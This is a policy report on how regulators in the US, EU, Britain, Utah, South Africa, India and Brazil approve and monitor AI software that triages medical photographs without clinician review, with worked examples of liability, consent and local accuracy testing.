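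Patients seldom get an explanation of a digital tool's limits. Ferlito and Mertes report that during the pandemic, Ugandan telemedicine services rarely told patients about the limits of the service or how it protected their data. A person who comes for a routine eye photograph has even less reason to suspect that the result is uncertain.

Pillay argues that patients have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and should be able to refuse it. The right to refuse is of little use if the only alternative is to go home untested, but telling patients about the AI still helps. Before taking the photograph, a health worker could tell the patient that no clinician will look at it, which diseases the software checks for, how often it misses them, and when to come back even if the result is normal.

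That last piece of advice could also reduce false reassurance. In the weak-software example, lowering *r* from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the share of sick people who reach care from 30% to 33%.

Consent should also cover storage, because the photographs and contact details kept for audits could do serious harm if they leaked. People receiving HIV care in Malawi told researchers they feared that digital records would reveal their status in small communities. A cervical screening programme that stores photographs alongside HIV results would have to address that fear. Legal protection may be weak. Uganda, for example, passed a data protection law in 2019 but only opened the office to enforce it in 2021, and oversight of digital health has remained limited.

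### Who is liable for a missed disease?

According to Pillay, South African legal precedent holds the human practitioner ultimately responsible. This makes sense when a doctor can overrule the software, but in unreviewed use the only practitioner involved may be a nurse who took the photograph and isn't trained to judge it. Pillay concludes that fully autonomous systems are unsuitable for high-stakes medical decisions because nobody can be held responsible for their errors.

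A country could assign the responsibility to somebody else, but Ferlito and Mertes found little sign of this in Uganda or Malawi. Digital health providers in Uganda often use broad disclaimers to shift responsibility onto users. In Malawi, responsibility is split among charities, donors, suppliers and the government, which leaves patients with almost no way to get redress.

A patient whose melanoma was missed would also struggle to prove a legal claim. The cancer may not be diagnosed until a year later, and the patient would have to show that the software was wrong at the time and that earlier treatment would have helped. This is nearly impossible unless the clinic has kept the photograph, the score, the threshold and the software version.

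Before the first patient arrives, the software contract should specify who pays for harm and protect health workers who follow the instructions. A health ministry could compensate patients itself, so that a villager would not have to sue a firm on another continent, and then recover the money from the company if the software performed worse than promised.

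## Which regulators have allowed unreviewed use, and on what conditions?

In most countries, a company needs permission to sell software that detects disease. The United States and the European Union have permitted products that give a result without a clinician looking at the image. England's health service uses one of them under extra conditions, and the US state of Utah now lets an app prescribe acne treatment from a face scan.

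### What an approval covers

A regulator approves a medical device only for a stated use. In photo triage, that use specifies a disease, a group of patients, a type of user and often a particular camera. IDx-DR, for example, is authorised to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. The authorisation does not cover using it on pictures from a hand-held camera or to look for glaucoma.

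These limits make sense because software that works with one camera may fail with another. The cervical screening software AVE did little better than guessing when researchers first tried it on a cheap phone, so permission to use it with any camera would have included that phone.

The stated use also determines whether a clinician must review the result. A company could sell one model as two products, one that advises dermatologists and one that discharges patients without review, and only the second would have permission for unreviewed use. A clinic therefore learns very little from a label such as "FDA-cleared" or "CE-marked" until it has read the stated use.

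### IDx-DR in the United States

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable product already on sale. The developer applied on 12 January 2018 and had authorisation by 11 April, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces.

The trial's targets were a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 82.5%. The observed sensitivity was 87.4%, with a confidence interval from 81.9% to 92.9%. That estimate met the target, but the true sensitivity could have been a few points below it. A smaller study of 24 people tested whether the result changed with the operator or the camera, and found 99.6% agreement across 240 sets of images.

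The authorisation covers one camera, the Topcon NW400, attached to a Windows computer with a secure internet connection. Clinics can buy the system only on a physician's order. The FDA tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referral. "Unreviewed" here means that nobody has to read the photographs, but a doctor is still responsible for acting on the result.

The FDA then created a new device category with "special controls" that every product in it must meet. eCFR's *Title 21*, the official online text of the US rules, lists these controls, and the main ones correspond closely to failures described in earlier sections.

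| What the maker must do | Failure it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Describe how camera hardware affects the results and set minimum specifications | Wrong results from an unfamiliar camera |
| Measure accuracy under the expected conditions of use | Laboratory results that don't hold in a clinic |
| Measure how results vary between users and between cameras | Results that depend on who took the picture |
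| Provide training and test whether it works | Blurred or badly aimed photographs |
| Define in advance which technical changes could affect safety | An update that changes accuracy unnoticed |
| Warn that the result is only for screening and that follow-up care is critical | False reassurance |

None of these controls requires anyone to keep checking a sample of patients with negative results once the product is on sale. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a doctor who sees a patient losing their sight may not connect it with a negative result from a photograph taken two years earlier.

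Later products have had an easier route because a company can now show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to one already in the category. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists clearances for AEYE Health, Eyenuk and Digital Diagnostics (the new name of IDx-DR's developer). Their products must still meet the special controls. AEYE's 2022 clearance, which Innolitics also reproduces, names the same Topcon camera.

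### When is software a medical device?

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains the four criteria, all of which a product must meet:

1. It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a medical test or sensor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms or the text of a report.
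3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

Photo triage fails the first criterion because the FDA counts any picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. Even a holiday photo that shows a mole could qualify. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant and software that ranks possible diagnoses from an image. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

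In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy for software that gives clinicians a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The change does not extend to photo triage. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that software that analyses images directly still counts as a device. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law.

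### Wellness apps and chatbots

The FDA revised its policy on consumer wellness products in the same month. It will not focus its oversight on some products that measure values such as blood glucose or blood pressure, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This applies only if the maker offers the product for general wellness and not for diagnosing disease. An app that calls a mole benign would therefore not qualify, though one that scores how hydrated a face looks might.

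The distinction between wellness products and medical devices offers limited reassurance, because a wellness label doesn't change how users act on a reading. The face-scanning app tested in Nigeria missed almost everyone with high systolic blood pressure, and someone who saw a normal reading on a similar wellness product could put off a proper test.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Classification as a medical device depends on a product's intended use, and chatbot makers usually say their products are not for diagnosis. Yet ChatGPT and Gemini both ranked possible diagnoses for hundreds of skin photographs when researchers asked them to, which is very close to one of the FDA's examples of a device. European and British rules also depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a chatbot can fall outside them while a less capable skin app has to comply.

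In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that checked people for melanoma and sent them home would rank high on both, while an app that chose an acne cream would rank high on independence but much lower on harm.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to spot a mistake. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper changes no policy and is not even draft guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

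The FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that lets companies use their products with real patients and collect data without first getting the usual authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant offers talking therapy through an AI voice on the phone. A similar pilot for photo triage would produce evidence sooner, but only if someone also checked the patients whom the software cleared.

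### Planned updates

An approval applies to the version the regulator assessed, and updates can change results a great deal. When researchers in South Africa compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB at the same threshold, version 7 missed three times as many tuberculosis cases.

For IDx-DR, the FDA accepted a protocol that defines how large a change has to be before the company must apply again. A newer option is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The eCFR already includes a category of radiology software with such a plan.

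A good plan for photo triage would require each new version to match the old one's sensitivity at the threshold clinics use, when tested on images from their cameras. The plan could not control changes made by others, such as a phone update that alters how the camera sharpens pictures.

### How the European Union sets the class

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the requirements for its stated purpose. For all but the lowest-risk software, the maker needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a member state.

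Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation, the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment depends on the worst harm those decisions may cause.

| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

If software wrongly clears a melanoma, the cancer can spread and kill the patient, which points to class III. In that class, the notified body examines each product's technical documents instead of sampling from a group of products. The maker must update its safety report at least once a year and publish a summary of the product's safety and clinical performance.

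The table does not classify software by autonomy. Software that only advises a dermatologist about melanoma could also be in class III, so the class alone doesn't permit use without a dermatologist. That permission has to come from the software's stated purpose.

DERM received its class III mark in 2025. Its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, describes it in the announcement *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* as the first AI legally authorised to make clinical decisions about skin cancer without oversight. The company reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists.

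These figures look like negative predictive values, and at a prevalence of 0.5%, clearing every patient would give a higher value than the dermatologists' figure. Neil Daly, the company's chief executive, also said that regulators had for the first time determined that AI could match or exceed specialists. The mark shows only that DERM met the legal requirements for its stated purpose.

### DERM Zero

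In June 2026 Skin Analytics launched DERM Zero, which doesn't need a dermoscope. The company calls it the first regulated device approved to assess skin cancer autonomously from a smartphone (Skin Analytics, 2026). It says patients will use the device through a healthcare provider, in primary care, pharmacies or community settings, and that it is working with partners to offer DERM Zero in Europe.

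HospiMedica's *CE-Marked Smartphone AI Enables Autonomous Skin Cancer Assessment at Point of Care* (2026) describes how the user takes one photograph showing where the mole is and another close up. Within seconds, the software either reports that no further action is needed or recommends a referral. It works with 33 phones, including recent iPhones and Samsung Galaxy models.

Neither account gives the smartphone version's sensitivity or specificity. The company says DERM has performed at least as well as a dermatologist who sees the patient in person, but the evidence for this comes from dermoscope images. A dermoscope lights the skin evenly and shows structures below the surface that an ordinary phone picture may miss. A pharmacist therefore cannot know from the older results how many melanomas DERM Zero would clear.

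The two accounts also omit which patients and lesions the product excludes. DERM, for example, does not assess palms, soles or nails. It would be useful to know whether the same limits apply. The accounts don't explain what happens when a photograph is unreadable. Both describe a result that either clears the lesion or refers the patient, and neither mentions whether the product can decline to assess a photograph.

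Before buying the product, a clinic should ask for the instructions for use and the published safety summary. EU law requires these documents to state the intended patients and users, known limits and performance. The clinic should then check that the accuracy figures come from phone pictures of patients like its own. A pharmacy will see many people without a doctor's referral, so a larger share of the software's alarms would be false there than in a hospital, even if it were equally accurate in both.

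### Does EU law require a human to oversee each result?

The EU's AI Act may allow unreviewed use, but it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. High-risk AI includes any AI medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override a result and stop the system.

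Article 14 requires an amount of oversight that suits the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, which implies that the law allows some autonomy. It does not require a clinician to look at every image before the patient goes home. A hospital could argue that it meets the duty with regular audits, a trained person in charge and a way to recall patients. A stricter reading is also possible, because someone who never sees a result has no real chance to override it. On that reading, a service would at least need someone patients and staff could ask to reconsider a decision.

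The duty did not yet apply when DERM Zero launched. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, which would leave them regulated mainly under the medical device rules.

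### Britain's two decisions

In Britain, different bodies approve devices and advise on their use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates which devices companies may sell. A device needs a British mark or, under current arrangements, a European CE mark. British rules still follow an older European directive that puts much diagnostic software in a lower risk class than Rule 11 would.

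NICE then considers whether the health service should use the product, given its cost, the quality of the evidence and the care patients would otherwise get. NICE cannot make an unapproved device legal, and a hospital does not have to buy a device just because it has a mark.

DERM's European mark covers decisions without a clinician, but NICE recommends it only for three years while the company collects more evidence, and asks for a second read for people with black or brown skin. A regulator could reasonably find that a device performs as its maker states while NICE doubts that the evidence covers all the patients an English hospital will see. A country that checked only for the European mark would miss those doubts.

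### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's pilot goes beyond triage because the software chooses the treatment. The pilot started in October 2026 and uses an app from Nolla Health. Users scan their face and fill in a medical history form. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that the app then rates the severity of the acne and selects from eight topical treatments. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and the app costs $4.99 a month.

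Physicians check less as the pilot goes on, according to TechSpot:

| Stage | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 patients | Reviews prescriptions each week, after the app has issued them |
| After that | Reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month |

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. In the last stage, if one prescription in 500 was seriously wrong and a physician checked 10% of prescriptions, the physician would find an average of one such error for every 5,000 issued.

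*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some of Utah's rules for 12 months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. The state does not endorse the product, and the company may not imply otherwise in its advertising. The company also may not sell users' data.

The company also may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical or medical harm caused by the app's output. In Uganda, by contrast, digital health providers often rely on broad disclaimers. A health ministry could copy this liability clause whichever software it chose.

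Utah's agreement cannot exempt the company from federal law, and the company remains responsible for any federal permission it needs. Under the FDA's interpretation of that law, software that analyses a face scan to assess acne would be a medical device, as would software that gives treatment advice directly to patients.

### Objections from medical bodies

The strongest objections to Utah's approach came before the acne pilot, when the state let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Board (2026) said a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it first, and asked for people with medical backgrounds to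 review all such proposals in advance.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. Reviewers scored the risk posed by each disagreement between the physician and the software. The system would have to show consistent safety before the second phase, in which physicians would review renewals soon after the software issued them. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state reported that incidents so far had posed no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

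The reply deals well with the first phase, when doctors approve every renewal, but the board is mainly concerned about later phases, when doctors see only some of them. Good results in the first phase show how often doctors agree with the software, but not whether anyone will notice a harmful renewal later. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does ask applicants, in *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, to set benchmarks for moving to the next phase and to explain how they would return to an earlier one if results got worse.

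The American Medical Association has objected to the acne pilot. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argues that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously, according to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted on a forum by Responsibility2nd (2026). The company, Nolla Health, says in the same summary that clinicians agree with its recommendations in more than 96% of cases, and the app must pass a case to a doctor if it cannot confidently choose a treatment.

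TechSpot also reports the chief executive's argument that the eight treatments can cause only local irritation or dryness. This is a fair point about the drugs, but a wrong diagnosis can still do harm, because someone whose spots are really an infection could lose weeks to a treatment that doesn't work. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what happened in the other 4%, since two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams.

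Doctors and businesses also disagree about national rules. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told the FDA that developers should answer for the safety and performance of these devices because they are best placed to evaluate them. The argument is stronger for unreviewed use, because no doctor has had a chance to catch errors. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device operates and how much harm it could cause, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

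### The conditions side by side

| Product | Who may use it | Equipment | For whom | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (United States) | Healthcare providers, on a physician's order | Topcon NW400 camera, Windows computer, internet | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Reports of serious harm; a new application for major changes |
| DERM (England) | NHS services with trained staff | Phone and approved dermoscope | People with a suspicious lesion of an eligible type; second read for black or brown skin | Evidence collection for three years, with yearly reviews by NICE |
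| DERM Zero (EU) | Healthcare providers, including pharmacies | One of 33 phones | People with a mole that needs checking; exclusions not given at launch | The maker's yearly safety report; no local audit described at launch |
| Nolla Health's app (Utah) | Patients themselves | Phone | People with mild to moderate acne | Physician review of the first 500 patients, then a sample |

A village clinic could meet some of these conditions fairly easily. IDx-DR's operators needed four hours of training. A clinic could buy a dermoscope or an approved phone, although a health worker's own cheap phone may not be on the list. Utah's final stage would also be manageable. If a clinic saw 100 patients a week, a remote doctor who checked 10% of them at seven minutes each would spend about five hours a month.

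IDx-DR's equipment is harder to provide. The clinic would need the Topcon camera and reliable power and internet, and the authorisation would not cover a cheaper hand-held camera. Patients would also need a diabetes diagnosis before having their eyes photographed, so a programme would have to offer blood tests to people who had never been tested.

NICE's condition for DERM would be just as hard to meet where most patients have black or brown skin, because almost everyone the software cleared would need a second read.

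Every product in the table also relies on care that the software does not provide. IDx-DR's instructions call for referral to an eye care provider if the result is positive or the software cannot read the patient's eyes even after drops. DERM Zero refers people through the provider's own specialist pathway, and Nolla Health's app needs a doctor for the cases it cannot handle. A clinic could have the right camera and trained staff, and follow all the other instructions, but have nowhere to refer patients.

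## What route to approval exists where the regulator is small?

To assess a photo triage product, a regulator needs staff who understand both software and clinical trials, and who know what to ask about the patients and cameras used in testing. Many countries have few such people, and some have no device law that clearly covers software. South Africa published its device regulations in December 2016, but its regulator, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA), had not begun registering individual products by September 2025, according to its *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Instead, SAHPRA licenses the companies that make or import devices, and those companies list their products with it.

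### Relying on another regulator

Reliance means that a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment when making its own decision, but remains responsible for that decision. The 2025 draft of SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline*, released for comment, describes four forms of reliance. SAHPRA published the final version in February 2026.

| Form | What the regulator does | Could it reveal a problem with local patients or phones? |
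|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Accepts the other authority's decision | No |
| Verification | Checks that the product is the same one the other authority approved | No |
| Abridged review | Reads part of the company's file, especially what is new for the local market | Yes, if that part covers local use |
| Joint assessment | Shares the work with other regulators | Possibly, if they look for it |

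Verification works well for a syringe, which does the same job in any country. It is much weaker for a skin app whose European approval is based on studies of mostly white patients and a list of tested phones. A regulator could confirm that a village clinic will get the same software that Europe approved and still not know how well it works on black skin, with cheaper phones or for fungal infections.

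South Africa partly corrects for this. For devices in its two higher risk classes, C and D, the regulator, SAHPRA, requires earlier approval from Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, or WHO prequalification, which is a check of the product's quality. But SAHPRA also expects the company to address whether a model trained abroad works equally well on South African patients, and it can ask for more evidence.

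The requirement for an earlier approval can also disadvantage software made for local patients. A South African company that trained a high-risk skin model on African patients would apparently need approval abroad, or from WHO, before selling it at home. The draft guideline provides a full evaluation for devices with no earlier approval, but that is little help until SAHPRA starts registering products.

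One authority can also rely on another that has itself relied on a third. allAfrica reports that WHO based its prequalification of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra, a laboratory test for tuberculosis, partly on a review by Singapore's regulator. Since South Africa accepts WHO prequalification, Singapore's judgement could also count in South Africa. This is reasonable for a test that detects a bacterium's DNA, but it would be riskier for photo triage, because each authority might assume that another had checked the software on patients like its own.

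Kenya, Rwanda and Botswana also check that a device matches one approved elsewhere, according to the consultancy RegDesk. A company planning to sell photo triage in those countries, or in Nigeria, should ask the regulator to say in writing whether approval covers use without a clinician.

### WHO's assessment of tuberculosis software

WHO has issued a conditional recommendation that directly addresses software reading chest X-rays without human review. A small regulator would need a similar recommendation for photographs. WHO's recommendation has no legal force of its own, so a country still has to decide whether a company may sell the software.

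For its 2021 recommendation, WHO considered only evaluations that used X-rays withheld from the software's developers, so that no company could train its product on the test images. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit newer products, and EATG reports that six passed. A health ministry can use that result without employing any software experts, although WHO still advises setting a local threshold.

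Skin disease would be harder to assess this way than eye disease. Testers would need photographs of many skin diseases on different skin tones, taken with many phones and each paired with a reliable diagnosis. Eye disease needs fewer kinds of camera, and experts already agree on how to grade it.

A joint working group of WHO and ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has also written general advice on regulating medical AI. ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022) recommends testing a system on independent data that represent the population and setting where it will be used, monitoring it more closely just after launch, and running randomised trials for some of the riskiest tools. WHO's publication of the same title states that these suggestions are not guidance, a regulatory framework or policy.

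The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, has published principles for machine learning in devices. SAHPRA used them to write its own, which include testing on representative patients, reporting results by age, sex and ethnicity, and watching for a fall in accuracy. A small regulator can use such principles as a list of questions to ask, but it still needs someone who can judge the answers.

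### What India requires

Of these countries, India has the most detailed rules on software that acts without a clinician. Its regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), issued final guidance on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) explains the binding Medical Devices Rules of 2017 and adds no new legal controls.

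A company must declare whether its software's output affects the next clinical step without anyone intervening, needs supervision, or only helps a user decide. The risk class of standalone software, from A (lowest) to D, depends on the condition and on what the software does.

| Condition | Diagnoses or treats | Triages or guides the next step | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
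| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

Under the Indian scheme, software for a serious condition may count as critical if people without clinical training use it with no specialist support. An app that triages leprosy might therefore move from class B to the higher-risk class C when a village volunteer uses it alone.

A company that trained or tested its model abroad must justify using the model in Indian clinics. It must also disclose where its data came from and which patient groups the data included. These duties apply even if another country has approved the product.

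### Brazil's two sets of rules

Brazil regulates medical software separately from doctors. The *Collegiate Board Resolution* (2022) from Anvisa, the country's device regulator, has applied to software since 1 July 2022. Companies notify Anvisa of software in the two lower risk classes and submit a fuller technical report for the two higher ones. The resolution has no specific requirements for AI, tests on Brazilian patients or use without a clinician. Anvisa has told Brazil's Congress that a revision will add mechanisms for AI, and Emergo by UL's *Brazil ANVISA announces priorities 2026-2027* lists that revision on Anvisa's agenda.

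Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine sets a stricter rule for doctors, who may use AI only as a support tool and must remain responsible for the final diagnosis (CFM (2026)). The rule took effect in August 2026 and covers systems already in use, according to *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026), a booklet from the Brazilian Medical Association (AMB).

A doctor who let software send patients home unreviewed would probably break this rule, even if Anvisa had accepted the product. The rule's effect on a programme run by nurses is less clear, because the council regulates doctors. The law firm Machado Meyer also questions the council's authority over the development and oversight of AI, in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*.

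Brazil exempts lower-risk software that a health service develops for its own use, provided the service keeps records showing that the software works. The service may not sell or donate it without going through Anvisa. A university hospital could therefore use such a tool in its own branches but would have to go through Anvisa before giving it to a village clinic run by someone else.

### Pilots, research and ministry programmes

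A pilot allows limited use while someone collects evidence. In India, a company can apply for a test licence to import a small number of copies for studies, demonstrations or training, but not for sale. It must justify the number of installations. A clinical study of a new kind of device there needs CDSCO's permission as well as ethics approval.

Researchers hope that African health ministries will adopt SkincAIr, a phone app for neglected tropical skin diseases, if a trial shows that it works. Dermatologists in Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo are to collect more than 3,500 images to train it. According to the trial record on Syfrah, a study will then follow 50 health workers and about 750 patients in each of Kenya, Ethiopia and Senegal. The workers will diagnose patients without the app for 12 months, with it for six, and without it again for six, while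 a dermatologist independently examines every patient.

The study is a good test of whether the app helps health workers, but it won't show that the app is safe without them. If patients arrive at a steady rate, only about 560 will come while the app is switched on. Many will have conditions outside the app's 11 target diseases, but even if every patient had one of the 11, in equal numbers, there would be only about 50 cases of each. The app could miss none of those 50 and still have a true miss rate of 6%.

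A health ministry can also buy a product for its own programme, but buying it does not replace any device approval the law requires. Where no such law exists, the purchase contract may be the only check. The ministry could use the contract to require a local test, specify which phones may be used and make the company pay for audits.

SAHPRA treats a general language model as a medical device only once somebody adapts it to a medical purpose, for example with an instruction prompt. A ministry that gave nurses a chatbot with instructions to triage rashes could therefore be supplying a medical device and be subject to the device rules.

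Regional approval is the least developed option. SAHPRA's draft guideline names the African Medicines Agency, an African Union body, as a possible source of shared assessments, but the requirements the guideline links to are also a draft, dated August 2021. A company should not plan a launch around this route yet.

| Route | Local test required? | Unreviewed use addressed? | Who monitors afterwards? |
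|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance in South Africa | Company must address local accuracy; no set test | Not specifically | Company; SAHPRA can inspect |
| WHO assessment for tuberculosis | WHO advises a local threshold | Yes | Mainly national programmes |
| African Medicines Agency | Not specified in South Africa's draft | Not specified | National regulators, possibly together |
| India | Justification for foreign data; sometimes a clinical study | Yes, company must declare it | Company, which reports to the regulator |
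| Brazil | No specific requirement | Doctors must keep the final decision | Company; Anvisa can inspect |
| Pilot or research study | The study can serve as one | Depends on the protocol | Researchers or the company |
| Ministry programme | Only if the ministry or the law requires it | Depends on the contract | Ministry and company |

### One skin app in two countries

Suppose a company has a European class III mark for a phone app that checks moles for cancer without a clinician. Most participants in its studies were white Europeans, and it has tested the app on 30 phones. It now wants health workers to use the app in a rural district, where most patients have brown or black skin and the workers own cheaper phones.

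| What the company must deal with | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence for the importer, which lists the app | An import licence from the central regulator |
| The European mark | Meets the need for an earlier approval | Doesn't remove the need to justify foreign data |
| Local patients | Show how well the app works on them, or justify and reduce the gap | Give evidence for relevant groups, and possibly run a clinical study |
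| Phones | Show that the app works in relevant settings | Test every hardware setup named on the label |
| No clinician | Provide safeguards, such as human oversight or a fallback | Declare the app autonomous |
| After launch | Check samples of cases and report incidents | Watch for falling accuracy and report unexpected serious harm within 15 days |

In South Africa, the company might try to address the missing evidence with a warning on the label, since SAHPRA accepts labelling or later monitoring as ways to reduce such gaps. But a warning that nobody has tested the app on dark skin would apply to most of the district's patients, so SAHPRA would have good reason to ask for a local study first.

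In India, the route depends on whether the regulator, CDSCO, has already approved a similar product. If it has, the company can compare its app with that product and justify any differences. If not, the app counts as investigational and normally needs a clinical study in India. CDSCO can waive the study only if there is no evidence, or even "theoretical possibility", that the app would behave differently in Indian patients. A skin app could hardly meet that standard, because its accuracy depends on skin tone and on which diseases are common.

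Neither country's document sets a minimum for sensitivity or for the number of patients. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a study as precise as the audit described earlier would need to examine about 14,600 people, which may be more than the district could manage.

The company could instead use health workers' own phones to measure sensitivity at a referral hospital, where patients with cancer are easier to find. It could then measure in the district how many photographs are unreadable, how many people the app refers and how many of those people reach care. The measured sensitivity would probably be too high, because hospital patients tend to have more advanced disease, but the company would still learn much more than it could from the European studies alone.

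### A small local test before launch

Thailand provides an example of a national test. In 2025 its tuberculosis division submitted the CAD4TB version 7 software for testing on 1,012 chest X-rays from five Thai institutions. Three certified radiologists read each image, and their majority view was the reference standard. The Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) reports that the software missed 91 of 585 tuberculosis images at the maker's threshold of 60, and 35 at a threshold of 46.

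The college chose 46 as the threshold using the same images, so it warns against adopting that value in clinics without further calibration. The test also used mostly hospital images and left out people with HIV, so a country with many HIV patients could not simply rely on the result.

A much smaller test could still catch a serious failure. A country could, for example, collect photographs of 30 confirmed cancers and 100 harmless lesions, taken with local phones, and block the launch if the software misses five or more of the cancers.

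| True sensitivity | Expected misses among 30 cancers | Chance of blocking the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 or 2 | 2% |
| 85% | 4 or 5 | 48% |
| 75% | 7 or 8 | 90% |
| 60% | 12 | over 99% |

This test would almost certainly catch software that a new phone had made nearly useless, but it would miss a fall to 85% about half the time. The test also needs the harmless lesions, because without them software that flagged everything would pass.

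Three dermatologists would each need about 15 hours to read the photographs, at seven minutes per photograph. Finding 30 cancers on dark skin, each confirmed by biopsy, could take much longer.

The main objection to such tests is delay, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also fears from new American rules. Delay does more harm where people have no other care. One compromise is to launch the software with a remote dermatologist also reading the photographs while the country collects cases for the test, and to allow unreviewed use only if the software passes.

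### Sharing the test between countries

If ten countries each contributed 30 cancers and 100 harmless lesions to a shared test, a company could take one test instead of ten. Each country would do as much reading as it would for its own test. If the true sensitivity were 95%, the 300 cancers would give an estimate accurate to about 2.5 percentage points.

A pooled result could hide a failure in one country. If the software caught 95% of cancers in nine countries and 60% in the tenth, its overall sensitivity would be 91.5%, enough to pass a 90% target. The testers should therefore publish each country's result as well. Even if a country had only 30 cancers, 12 misses would be obvious.

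The organisers would also have to keep the photographs secret and limit how often a company could try, so that it couldn't submit one version after another until one passed by luck. They would need new photographs as phones changed, and patients' consent to share images across borders. This work would need funding every year, and charging each company a fee could discourage small local developers.

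Stored photographs cannot show whether a health worker will photograph the right mole or hold the phone steady, so each country would still need a short supervised trial in its own clinics. But its few experts could work on that trial instead of repeating an accuracy test that its neighbours had already done.
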